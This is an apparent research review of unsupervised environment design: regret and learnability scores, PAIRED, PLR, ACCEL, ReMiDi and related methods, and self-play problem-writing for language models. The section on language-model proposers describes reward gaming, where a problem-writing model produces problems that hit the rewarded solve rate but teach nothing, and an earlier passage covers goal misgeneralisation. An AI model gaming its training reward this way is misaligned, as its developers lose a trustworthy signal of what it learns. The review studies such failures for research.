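The team compared PAIRED with domain randomisation, with a minimax builder (the same network without the antagonist) and with small populations of minimax builders and agents, as a rough substitute for POET. They ran each method five times and tracked the number of blocks, the distance from start to goal and the length of the shortest route, counted as zero if no route existed. They also recorded the length of the shortest route in the mazes that the agents solved.

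Under domain randomisation, these measures stayed flat or varied at random. The minimax agents, with or without populations, learned to solve mazes about as long as those solved by agents trained on random mazes. Only PAIRED kept producing longer solvable routes, and its agents learned to solve more complex mazes.

The team then tested the agents on human-designed layouts they had never seen. Agents from all three methods (PAIRED, minimax and domain randomisation) did well on simple layouts, although the minimax agents did noticeably worse with 50 blocks. On a labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for minimax and none for domain randomisation. On a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% and the others never did. Each maze had only 50 attempts per method, so 18% is nine successes. The ranking fits the complexity measures, but even PAIRED's agents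 failed most of their attempts on both mazes.

### When the gap closes or misleads

PAIRED depends on the antagonist outperforming the protagonist on the levels the protagonist should train on. In the three-level example, suppose the antagonist never gets through the winding maze but crosses the open room in 25 steps. The estimated regret is then negative for the maze and 0.09 for the room, so the builder picks the room, where the protagonist has little left to learn. A hard level that neither agent can solve has no higher estimated regret than an impossible one.

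The estimate can also be wrong when the agents behave alike. If both always cross the open room in 50 steps, the estimated regret is zero, although a better route exists. PAIRED partly protects against this by comparing the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. If both agents solve the winding maze one time in four, the antagonist's best attempt scores 0.64 and the protagonist's average is 0.16, so the estimated regret is 0.48. But this works only when results vary between attempts.

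The way the builder places objects can leave it without a learning signal early in training. In one version, the builder went through all 169 squares in order and chose what to put in each. At first, when its choices were random, it probably produced mostly impossible mazes. Both agents would have failed in these, so the builder would have had no regret to learn from. The agents ended up solving mazes with an average route of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the standard version.

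The builder's learning problem is difficult even with a good encoding. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, list three reasons. The builder makes a long series of choices before it gets any reward, the number of possible levels is enormous, and both agents keep changing, so a level that earned reward earlier may earn none later. In their maze experiments, the builder's choices became less varied before training had finished. In one set of runs, it kept making emptier mazes, and the agents did poorly on the test layouts.

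The builder failed differently in a racing simulator, where it set the 12 points that defined a track. Early in training, it found tracks on which the antagonist did much better than the protagonist, and the protagonist never caught up. After about two million training steps, the tracks became very simple, but the builder kept receiving its reward because the antagonist still did well on them and the protagonist didn't. After five million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round a simple circular track. Jiang describes such tracks as ones that happen to favour the antagonist.

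The regret in this case was real, since the tracks were drivable and the antagonist was driving them. Even when a level is solvable and has high regret, a particular learner may not learn from it.

### Repairing PAIRED

Mediratta and colleagues tested several fixes. They gave both the builder and the agents an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied choices. They also tried behavioural cloning, in which the protagonist learns partly by imitating the antagonist. This makes sense because the antagonist can often do exactly what the protagonist can't. In a two-way version, each agent imitates the other.

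Agents trained on mazes with 25 blocks and were then tested on 12 unseen layouts. With standard PAIRED, they succeeded in 24% of attempts on average. The entropy bonus raised this to 45%, and combining the bonus with one-way cloning raised it to 59%. Cloning without the bonus gave only 18%, although results varied so much between runs that it may be no worse than standard PAIRED.

The best combination depended on the environment. Two-way cloning with the entropy bonus worked best on the racing tracks but reached only 39% on the 25-block mazes. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus alone worked best. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that cloning helps little when the two agents are already equally good. Cloning may also weaken the builder's signal by making the agents more alike, because the builder is rewarded for the difference between them.

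They also replaced the learned builder with random changes to existing levels, still choosing among them by the gap between the agents. This did worse than PAIRED with the entropy bonus in the mazes, but better than standard PAIRED on the walking-robot terrain used to test POET. The experiments suggest that the loss of variety was PAIRED's most serious problem in mazes, and that fixing it requires careful tuning.

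### Sampling and replaying levels

A simpler method, Robust PLR, solved 64% of attempts on the same 12 layouts, slightly more than the best version of PAIRED. PLR, or prioritised level replay, has no builder to train. It generates levels at random, estimates the learner's regret on each, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer. In the robust version, the learner trains only on levels from the buffer, and its attempts at new levels serve only to score them. A related method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to levels from the buffer and keeps the promising results.

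A teacher can estimate regret without an antagonist by subtracting the score the learner can currently expect on a level from its highest score there so far. The highest score on a sealed maze is 0, so the maze doesn't qualify for the buffer. But a solvable maze that the learner has never solved doesn't qualify either, and other problems with such estimates can mislead the teacher even on solvable levels.

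Random levels can also be a stronger alternative than PAIRED's first experiments suggested. A later overview, *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that well-tuned domain randomisation usually beats PAIRED. Training length may explain part of the disagreement. Jiang notes that the original PAIRED results came after three billion steps, while Jiang's own maze comparison stopped at 250 million. If PAIRED needs that much more training to do well, though, that is a practical disadvantage.

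According to the overview, replay also has a drawback, because a learner that sees the same levels many times can learn to recognise each one and memorise a route through it. Such a learner has zero regret on every training level, so it meets the minimax regret standard, but it may fail in a new maze. The guarantee covers only the training levels, and any real training run contains a finite number of them.

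### Instructions that don't fit the level

Methods that start from random levels depend on some of those levels being solvable. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which very few are. Earlier work in this line varied the level but kept the same task, such as reaching a goal. The paper's system, ATLAS, also varies the instruction. The level and instruction can easily be incompatible, such as an instruction to open a red door in a level with no doors.

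ATLAS represents each instruction as a reward machine, a set of states that records how much of the task the agent has completed. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine moves to its second state when the agent faces a ball. The machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent then faces a red square. The agent's network receives this machine and the agent's view of the level.

Levels had up to six rooms, and instructions had one to five steps. When the team chose levels and instructions independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Choosing only instructions that mentioned objects present in the level raised this to 83.4%, but didn't guarantee a solution, because the key to a door could be somewhere the agent can't reach. Often, the only way to be certain a task is solvable would be to solve it while generating it.

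ATLAS therefore applies Robust PLR and ACCEL to whole pairs. It estimates the learner's regret on each pair and stores those with the highest regret for training. The ACCEL version also edits both halves of a pair, for example by moving an object, adding a room or adding a step to the instruction. If the agent completes only part of a task, ATLAS can turn the completed part into a separate, easier task, or make a new task that starts where the agent stopped.

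Only 2.7% of pairs were solvable, and an agent trained by domain randomisation solved almost nothing. In both versions of ATLAS, the share of solvable pairs in the buffer rose to nearly 100% during training. Both versions did far better than domain randomisation on 150 hand-designed problems. One of these requires the agent to face a square without unlocking a particular blue door, because opening the door makes the task impossible.

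Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 83.4% of pairs solvable. Domain randomisation solved about 91.6% of the hand-designed problems, as many as the two versions of ATLAS, which had improved by only 1 to 3%. This is good evidence that the scarcity of solvable pairs caused the earlier difference. It also means that selecting by regret may add little to the final result when most random tasks are solvable.

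Another version of ATLAS avoids the random search for solvable pairs by starting every pair with one room, one object and a one-step instruction, then adding all the complexity through repeated edits. This version did about as well as the others on the hand-designed problems. ACCEL normally made seven to ten changes per edit, and its performance fell by about 40% when it made only one.

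## Teacher scores that pick levels with nothing left to teach

A teacher that picks levels by regret should avoid both impossible levels and mastered ones, because the learner's score can't improve on either. This can fail for two reasons. Some levels have regret that no learner could remove, so even a teacher that knows the exact regret can get stuck on them. Practical teachers also rarely know the exact regret, and the usual estimates tend to be high on levels the learner already solves.

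### Regret that no learner can remove

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) uses a T-shaped maze to show how exact regret can mislead. The agent walks to a junction and turns left or right. It earns 1 for the arm with the goal and −1 for the other. The agent can't see the goal, so mazes with the goal on the left look the same as those with it on the right.

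The best an agent can do across both mazes is guess, for an average score of 0. But regret compares the agent with the best policy for each maze, which scores 1 (in the left-hand maze, that policy is "turn left"). A guessing agent therefore has a regret of 1 in both. Always turning left would cut the regret to 0 in the left-hand maze but raise it to 2 in the other. More practice won't help, because the agent can't tell which maze it is in.

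Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where the agent earns up to 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, so a teacher that maximises regret picks a T-maze over any ordinary maze, including ones the agent has never solved. At equilibrium, it picks each T-maze half the time and never picks an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

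The agent still meets the minimax regret standard, which depends only on the level where its regret is highest. That regret is 1 and nothing can lower it, so the agent would meet the standard whether it solved every ordinary maze or none of them.

### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter standard, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which a learner reaches through a series of games. The teacher and learner first play the usual regret game until neither can do better. The procedure then freezes how the learner acts after any history of observations and actions that can arise within an episode on the levels the teacher chose. The teacher loses access to those levels, and a new regret game begins on the rest. This continues until the teacher has used every level.

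In the example, the teacher can no longer choose T-mazes after the first game, and the learner keeps guessing in them. That leaves only ordinary mazes, where the learner can reduce its regret to zero.

Beukman and colleagues proved that each new game leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and can't raise the worst regret on the remaining ones. The learner may still fall short of the best possible performance on the remaining levels, because some may begin exactly like an earlier level, where its behaviour is already frozen.

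A simpler repair than freezing would be to have the learner minimise its worst regret afresh from every situation it reaches, but this fails. Suppose an agent is in one of two worlds, receives a signal that is right 99% of the time, and must bet $100 on which world it is in. Following the signal wins $98 on average in either world, so the worst regret is $2. But minimax regret takes no account of probabilities. If the agent recalculates it after seeing the signal, both worlds count equally, so the agent tosses a coin, which has a worst regret of $100.

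### What the refinement achieved, and its price

ReMiDi, the algorithm for the new standard, builds on Robust PLR, which stores high-regret levels in a buffer and trains only on those. ReMiDi periodically starts a new buffer and rejects any level that the agent can't tell apart from one in an earlier buffer. It also updates the agent only on the parts of an episode that couldn't have come from an earlier level.

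In one experiment, half of all randomly generated levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR, using exact regret, soon trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on unseen ordinary mazes. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and did much better on the same test. The pattern was similar when half the levels blanked out the agent's view, although the Robust PLR agent, which trained almost entirely on those levels, still solved many of the test mazes.

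The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. Each level either shows the agent the correct lever or hides it. Points count ten times as much when the answer is hidden, so a random guesser's regret there is about 19.7, while regret on a level that shows the answer is at most 2. The Robust PLR and ReMiDi agents both met the minimax regret standard, and both found the hidden lever about one time in 64, as expected from guessing. When the level showed the answer, the ReMiDi agent was always right, but the Robust PLR agent failed because it had hardly ever trained on such levels.

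Beukman and colleagues also mixed ordinary walking tasks for four simulated robots with levels that rewarded or punished an arbitrary action the robot could not know. On the walking task, ReMiDi's average scores ranged from 193 to 344 across the four robots, compared with −50 to 126 for Robust PLR.

In theory, ReMiDi could need as many games as there are levels, and each game has to reach equilibrium, which nobody can guarantee. Beukman and colleagues ran two to four games of fixed length. ReMiDi also needs a way to check whether an episode could have come from an earlier level, which is a harder requirement to meet. They repeated the agent's actions on every level in the earlier buffers, which works only if the same actions always have the same results. In an environment with chance events, designers would have to fix the random outcomes as part of each level or train a model for this check.

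They designed all of these experiments to contain a lot of irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, a single policy can do well on every level, so no regret is irreducible. They also suggest that existing teachers avoid stagnation partly because their regret estimates are so imprecise. If so, better estimates could make stagnation more common.

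### Two ways to estimate regret

Most of these teachers, including ACCEL, are versions of PLR and replay the stored levels with the highest scores. A common rule makes a level's chance of replay proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the top level comes up twice as often as the second. The rule also favors levels the learner hasn't seen for a while, because their scores may be out of date.

The score is supposed to approximate regret, and the two usual formulas both rely on the learner's value function. This is a part of its network that predicts how much reward is still to come. Let *V*(*o*ₜ) be the prediction from what the learner observes at step *t*, *R*ₜ the reward at that step and γ a discount slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error is

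δₜ = *R*ₜ + γ*V*(*o*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*o*ₜ)

which is positive when a step turns out better than predicted. Positive value loss, or PVL, adds up the errors from each step onwards, replaces negative totals with zero and averages over the *T* steps of the episode:

PVL = (1/*T*) × Σₜ max(0, Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ), with *k* running from *t* to *T*

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of errors further ahead. The other estimate, maximum Monte Carlo or MaxMC, compares the prediction with the highest score the learner has ever achieved on the level, *R*max:

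MaxMC = (1/*T*) × Σₜ (*R*max − *V*(*o*ₜ))

Both formulas misestimate regret when the learner's predictions are wrong. Suppose a learner always solves an easy maze with the best possible score, 0.9, but predicts only 0.5 throughout because the maze looks like harder ones. Its true regret is 0. Ignoring the discount, MaxMC is 0.4, and PVL is also positive because every attempt ends better than predicted. Now suppose the learner also predicts 0.5 in a similar-looking maze, which it could solve but never does. Its true regret there is 0.9, but MaxMC is −0.5 because its best score so far is 0, and PVL is 0 because nothing ever goes better than predicted. Either formula would lead the teacher to replay the maze the learner has already mastered.

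### Buffers full of mastered levels

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens in JaxNav, a simulator they built in which a wheeled robot uses laser distance readings to steer round obstacles to a goal. They ran the best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins by the agent's success rate. They then ran the agent on these levels again and recorded each level's scores.

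On solvable levels, regret should fall as the solve rate rises, so a good estimate of regret would correlate negatively with success. Rutherford and colleagues found positive correlations with success, +0.61 for MaxMC and +0.51 for PVL. MaxMC scores were unrelated to learnability. PVL scores were weakly related to it, but varied so much that many mastered levels ranked alongside those the robot could learn from. The team suspects that the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees so little of its surroundings can't predict its own success well.

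That test used one agent in one simulator. The contents of the buffers, averaged over three full training runs per method, provide broader evidence. Learners solved an average of 84% to 85% of attempts on the levels in PLR's buffers and 94% to 97% on those in ACCEL's. The median level had a solve rate of at least 95%. Average learnability, which has a maximum of 0.25, was between 0.01 and 0.02. Random levels sampled during other runs also averaged 0.01, so by this measure the levels selected using regret estimates were little better than random ones.

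A collapse to trivial tasks is therefore easy to miss. The buffer stays full and every level in it has a high score, so the teacher's records make it look as if the learner still has plenty to learn.

### Training on levels the learner sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues replaced estimated regret with learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solve rate. They took the measure from Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that, in two simple settings, choosing the task with the highest learnability gives the greatest expected improvement at each step. In this formula, *p* is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and 1 − *p* is the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it measures how inconsistent the learner is.

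| Solve rate | Learnability | Regret if the level is solvable and success scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling for Learnability needs no value function to choose levels. For JaxNav, it generated 5,000 random levels, ran the current policy on each for 2,000 steps and kept the 100 with the highest learnability. The policy trained on those for 50 updates before the method chose a new set. In some environments, half of each training batch consisted of random levels.

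The chosen levels had an average learnability of 0.22 and a solve rate of 59%. In JaxNav and in Minigrid, the standard maze benchmark, agents trained with this method were more reliable on their hardest levels than agents trained with PLR or ACCEL. In XLand-Minigrid, a collection of grid worlds with varying rules and goals, the method beat PLR and random levels. With four robots in JaxNav, it clearly beat every other method tested, while the regret-based methods did no better than random levels.

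Replacing MaxMC with learnability also improved PLR and ACCEL, which is good evidence that the score was the weak point. Much of the benefit seems to come from leaving out levels with a solve rate of 0 or 1. When every other level was given the same score, the method still beat the regret-based ones in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by a smaller margin. In JaxNav, a score that peaked at a solve rate of 0.6 did best. The exact peak mattered little, although a peak at 0.99 did badly.

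The method needs many extra attempts just to measure solve rates. With the JaxNav settings, each round used 10 million simulator steps to choose levels and about 6.6 million to train on them. Choosing levels took little time because the simulator ran thousands of them in parallel on a graphics processor and no learning calculations were needed. A full single-robot run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for standard PLR and 84 for Robust PLR. Rutherford and colleagues gave their method fewer training updates in that comparison to make up for the extra time. With a slow simulator or a real robot, choosing levels could take far too long.

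Learnability in this form also applies only where an attempt either passes or fails and the environment has no chance events. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) removed the pass-or-fail restriction by using the variance of the learner's total reward over repeated attempts. This method still requires an environment without chance events, because in a game of pure luck the variance would stay high however long the learner trained.

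### Testing on the worst levels

Researchers had usually compared these methods on a few hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues object that such mazes are an arbitrary sample and don't test the main claim for regret-based training, that it produces agents without serious weaknesses. An agent can solve every maze in a small set and still fail on a whole class of levels missing from that set.

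They borrowed a measure from finance, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result in the worst cases. They sampled 10,000 random solvable levels and gave each agent ten attempts at every level. They then took the α% of levels on which that agent had done worst, ran the agent on them again and reported its success rate in the second run. At α = 1, this is the agent's success rate on its own worst 100 levels. The second run is necessary because an agent may have done badly on some of these levels the first time only through bad luck.

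In Minigrid, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes, but Sampling for Learnability was significantly better on the worst random levels. Averaging over all levels can obscure this difference. In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates over 10,000 levels because they all solved the great majority, and they differed only on the hardest ones.

CVaR can also miss weaknesses, because it covers only the levels that random generation tends to produce. If a skill matters in one random level in 50,000, a sample of 10,000 will probably not test it.

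### A regret estimate that looks for missed chances

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2025) examines rare skills by adding a key and a locked door to the standard maze. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore both and walk to the goal, but in a few, the door blocks the only route, so the agent has to find the key first. These levels are the most important for training, and a teacher that prefers levels the agent already solves will skip them.

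Mead and colleagues point out that PVL rewards levels that go better than expected, whereas a hard level usually goes worse. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage or MNA, looks for moments when the learner's prospects were better than the eventual result. For a stretch of *n* steps starting at step *t*, let

*A*ⱼ = the discounted reward over the first *j* steps + γʲ*V*(*s*ₜ₊ⱼ)

where *s*ₜ₊ⱼ is the state reached after those steps. *A*ⱼ is the total reward the learner could expect, judged *j* steps into the stretch. The estimated regret is

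*G*ₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = max(*A*₀, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) − *A*ₙ

Suppose an agent predicts a reward of 0.5 at the start of a maze, 0.8 when it sees the goal and 0.2 after a wrong turn. If we ignore the discount, its estimated regret is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. MNA averages such gaps over different starting points and lengths. Because an overoptimistic prediction could give an impossible level a high score, MNA is zero for any level the agent has never solved.

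Mead and colleagues also changed how a learned teacher builds levels. PAIRED's teacher finishes the whole maze before it gets any reward, so it can't easily learn which walls mattered. In their method, DEGen, the teacher fills in squares only as they come into the agent's view, and it is rewarded for each part of the maze according to the estimated regret at that point in the episode. The teacher therefore gets feedback much more often, and only on squares the agent sees.

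The table gives solve rates on unseen, hand-designed levels, averaged over eight training runs. The last column is for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to storage places.

| Method | Ordinary mazes | Mazes that need the key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
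| Sampling for Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

In the key mazes, PLR with either of the usual estimates did much worse than random levels, so choosing levels by a bad score can be worse than choosing them at random. PLR with MNA used the same random generator and reached 84%. DEGen also needed MNA. When Mead and colleagues trained its teacher on PVL or MaxMC, the agents did no better than those trained on random levels, and generally worse.

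DEGen's advantage was largest on big mazes. After training on grids of 21 by 21 squares, its agents solved 80% of the key mazes, compared with 43% for PLR with MNA. At 17 by 17, the results were nearly the same, at 78% and 77%. DEGen takes about 26 hours to train, almost four times as long as PLR, and it works only if the program can tell which parts of a level the agent is looking at. That is easy in a grid but much harder in a realistic three-dimensional world.

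The Sokoban results show that no single score is best everywhere. MaxMC beat MNA by 30 percentage points when used with ACCEL. Mead and colleagues suggest this is because most random Sokoban levels are impossible and the rest are often hard, which favours a score that leans towards easier levels. Sampling for Learnability solved only 2%, probably partly because so few random levels had a solve rate above zero. Mead and colleagues reused the maze settings for Sokoban without retuning them, so some of these gaps could shrink.

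*TRACED* (2025) changes the estimate by adding a term to PVL for how badly a model predicts the next state. The paper proves that this reduces the estimate's worst-case error, but only if the term has the right weight, which depends on constants that are hard to know in advance.

### Adding novelty to regret

Instead of correcting the estimate, Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, combine it with a score for unfamiliar experience. Their method, CENIE, records the situations the learner has recently met and the actions it took, and fits a statistical model to them. A new level counts as novel if the learner's experience in it is improbable under that model:

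novelty = −(average log-probability of the situation-action pairs met on the level)

This measure needs only one agent, unlike the measure in Enhanced POET. The teacher then chooses levels by a weighted mix of their novelty rank and estimated regret rank.

PLR's agents solved a maze of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any they had trained on, in close to 50% of attempts with the novelty score and less than 10% without it. ACCEL gained almost nothing from novelty on the same maze but improved on five of six tests with the walking robot. In the robot task, standard ACCEL mostly replayed easy and moderate terrain throughout training, while the version with novelty gradually added challenging courses. By a rough measure, adding novelty increased the share of all situations and actions that the robot experienced from 42.5% to 47.6% for ACCEL and from 43.4% to 55.3% for PLR.

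Teoh and colleagues suggest that irreducible regret could explain why ACCEL stayed with easy terrain. But their experiments used PVL, which is often high even on levels the learner has mastered, so a bad estimate of regret could produce the same pattern. Telling the two explanations apart would require calculating regret exactly, which nobody can do for a walking robot. The novelty score may help in either case, since a level the learner has practised many times soon stops being novel.

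### Is regret or learnability the better target?

Rutherford and colleagues built a teacher for single-robot JaxNav that sampled only solvable levels and scored each by 1 − *p*, which is close to exact regret. It matched Sampling for Learnability on both the worst random levels and the hand-designed ones. The same score performed poorly when the teacher could also choose unsolvable levels. In that environment, regret was as good a target as learnability, provided the teacher could exclude unsolvable levels.

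Regret has stronger theoretical support than learnability. When the teacher maximises regret, the teacher loses whatever the learner gains, and Monette and colleagues used this to design a training procedure that provably converges to a local equilibrium. Earlier work had proved only what would hold if training reached an equilibrium. The new proof assumes a fixed, finite set of levels and a teacher that learns much faster than the learner. It doesn't extend to learnability, because a learner that improves from a solve rate of 0.1 to 0.5 raises the teacher's score along with its own. Monette and colleagues still relaxed the proof's assumptions in their experiments and used their generalised form of learnability, because it worked better in practice.

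Regret can also expose a learner that has picked up the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in only one maze in 1,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 of the average score, so ordinary training can stop with the mouse still doing this. A teacher that maximises regret would choose those rare mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a learner within a small margin of the minimax regret optimum stays within that margin of the best score under any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, regret-based methods learned the wrong goal less often than training on random levels, though they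 sometimes still failed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested learnability on this problem. There is reason to expect it to do poorly, because a mouse that always runs to the corner has a solve rate of 0 wherever the cheese is somewhere else. Learnability is then 0 too, and the teacher would not pick the mazes that could correct the mouse. Exact regret would be at its maximum in these mazes. But MaxMC and MNA would also miss them until the mouse happened to find the cheese at least once, so the estimates that teachers can use may not share exact regret's advantage.

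The main argument for learnability is that a teacher can measure it by counting successes. Mitsides and colleagues used it with their code-written Craftax levels for this reason, citing the evidence that PVL and MaxMC track learnability poorly. Teachers that write problems for language models often use similar scores based on solve rates.

However, learnability still fails in the T-maze. An agent that guesses at the junction succeeds half the time, so the level keeps the maximum learnability of 0.25 indefinitely. Learnability works better in the lever game, where one success in 64 gives a score of only 0.015. So learnability is low on levels where blind guessing nearly always fails, but it can't distinguish a level the agent solves half the time by guessing from a skill it has half mastered. A teacher could tell them apart by checking whether the solve rate rises after practice.

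For pass-or-fail tasks that take little compute to attempt, learnability is currently the better choice because it is accurate where the usual regret estimates are not. Regret remains the better standard for judging a finished agent, since it counts every solvable level the agent fails. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that training on learnability alone leaves those levels out, because a hard but solvable level gets the same score of zero as an impossible one. Its method trains a separate classifier to predict which levels are feasible, so that the learner can keep practising on hard ones before its first success.

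## Language models that game the reward for writing hard problems

Rutherford and colleagues' teacher counted successes on levels that a random generator had already made. A language model that writes problems can use the same count, but training also changes what it writes. If its reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds, it can learn to write problems that the solver solves at the rewarded rate but learns nothing useful from. Most self-play systems for language models reward the problem-writing model this way. The clearest evidence of harm comes from a training run much longer than usual.

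### Two formulas for a good problem

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues' system of Python tasks, the proposer earns 1 − *p* for a task with solve rate *p*, or nothing if *p* is 0 or 1. A proposal that won't run or breaks the required format earns −1. Training starts from a single example, a program that returns its input. In later rounds, the prompt includes a few of the model's earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. This training raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only code.

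Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the same idea to mathematics questions in ordinary language, where no program checks the answer. R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. The solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats its most common answer as correct. If *p̂* is the share of attempts that give that answer, the proposer's reward is

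*r* = 1 − 2|*p̂* − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers matched the most common one.

The two formulas favour different problems. In Absolute Zero, a task the solver gets right once in ten attempts earns 0.9, and one it gets right five times earns 0.5. In R-Zero, a question earns 0.2 if one answer in ten matches the most common answer, and 1 if five do. R-Zero's *p̂* measures how often the solver's answers agree, not how often they are correct. If five of the ten answers are 12, the question earns the full reward even if the correct answer is 15.

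Huang and colleagues compared the trained proposer with an untrained copy to see whether training it was worthwhile. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

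Training the proposer helped every model, but only the smaller Qwen model gained more than two points. The effect was similar in Absolute Zero, where leaving the proposer untrained lowered the average from 46.8 to 45.4. That test understates the difference between a fixed proposer and a changing one, because the proposer shared a network with the solver and still changed as the solver learned. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered the average more, to 43.8.

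R-Zero's gains also didn't last. A 0.6-billion-parameter model's score peaked after one round and then fell. A 4-billion-parameter model's score rose for three rounds to 49.1, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. Huang and colleagues conclude that a larger model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. It is unclear from this result whether the proposer's reward caused the decline, because errors in the solver's majority answers could have the same effect.

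### What the solve rate leaves out

Zhao and colleagues define the proposer's reward as the model's expected improvement after training on the task, and they estimate that improvement from the solve rate alone.

Suppose a solver succeeds half the time on each of two problems. One is a step in a proof it can't yet complete, and the other is a sum of forty long numbers, which it sometimes gets wrong through a slip. Both problems earn the proposer the same reward under either formula, assuming that R-Zero's majority answer is correct. They would also produce equally strong training signals by Bay and Yearick's calculation, because the solve rate determines the signal's strength. But practice on the first may help the solver finish the proof, while practice on the second mostly makes it better at long sums.

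*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises this objection about a system that trains a model to use tools on images. A question can leave the solver uncertain without requiring a tool, so R-Zero's reward doesn't reliably indicate whether the question teaches tool use. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) proposes rewarding disagreement among several solvers instead of one solver's uncertainty, to steer the proposer towards harder questions. This might exclude questions that confuse only one model, but several solvers can also disagree about a long sum, so the new reward still doesn't measure what a problem teaches.

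### A long run on 3,323 theorems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer on such a reward for much longer. They worked in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in which a compiler checks every proof. The solver therefore couldn't earn reward for a wrong proof, and any useless problems had to come from the proposer.

The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. Software had translated most of them from ordinary mathematical language, which can introduce errors, so the team first removed those that other models had disproved or judged impossible. They also removed the easiest ones.

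Self-Guided Self-Play uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every theorem. For each theorem still unproved in the run, the proposer receives the statement and writes one simpler, related problem, which the solver also attempts eight times. The solver then trains only on its correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of at most one half.

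The third copy, called the Guide, judges the proposer's problems. The proposer's reward is the product of two scores:

*R* = *R*solve × *R*guide

*R*solve is 1 − *p*, except that it is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the solve rate is among the top 30% in that round. For *R*guide, the Guide rates the problem's relevance to the unproved theorem from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also gives 1 for redundancy if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it doesn't. Then

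*R*guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

If the complexity is 3 or 4, *R*guide is automatically 0. Suppose the solver proves a new problem in two of eight attempts, which puts it outside the top 30%, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. *R*solve is 0.75 and *R*guide is 6, so the product is 4.5. A problem with the same solve rate and relevance but a conclusion made of several unrelated alternatives would get a reward of 0. The system then rescales all the rewards in a round to lie between 0 and 1.

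The main run lasted more than 200 rounds and produced about eight million model outputs. Bailey and colleagues measured progress by the share of the 3,323 theorems that the solver had proved at least once. As a baseline, they trained the same solver by ordinary reinforcement learning on the theorems alone, and it proved 1,977 of them (59.5%) in four million outputs. Self-Guided Self-Play eventually proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 theorems that this baseline had not proved.

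That run used twice as many generations, which explains some of the difference. But it took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the highest score the team projected for ordinary reinforcement learning, so the extra generations can't explain all of it.

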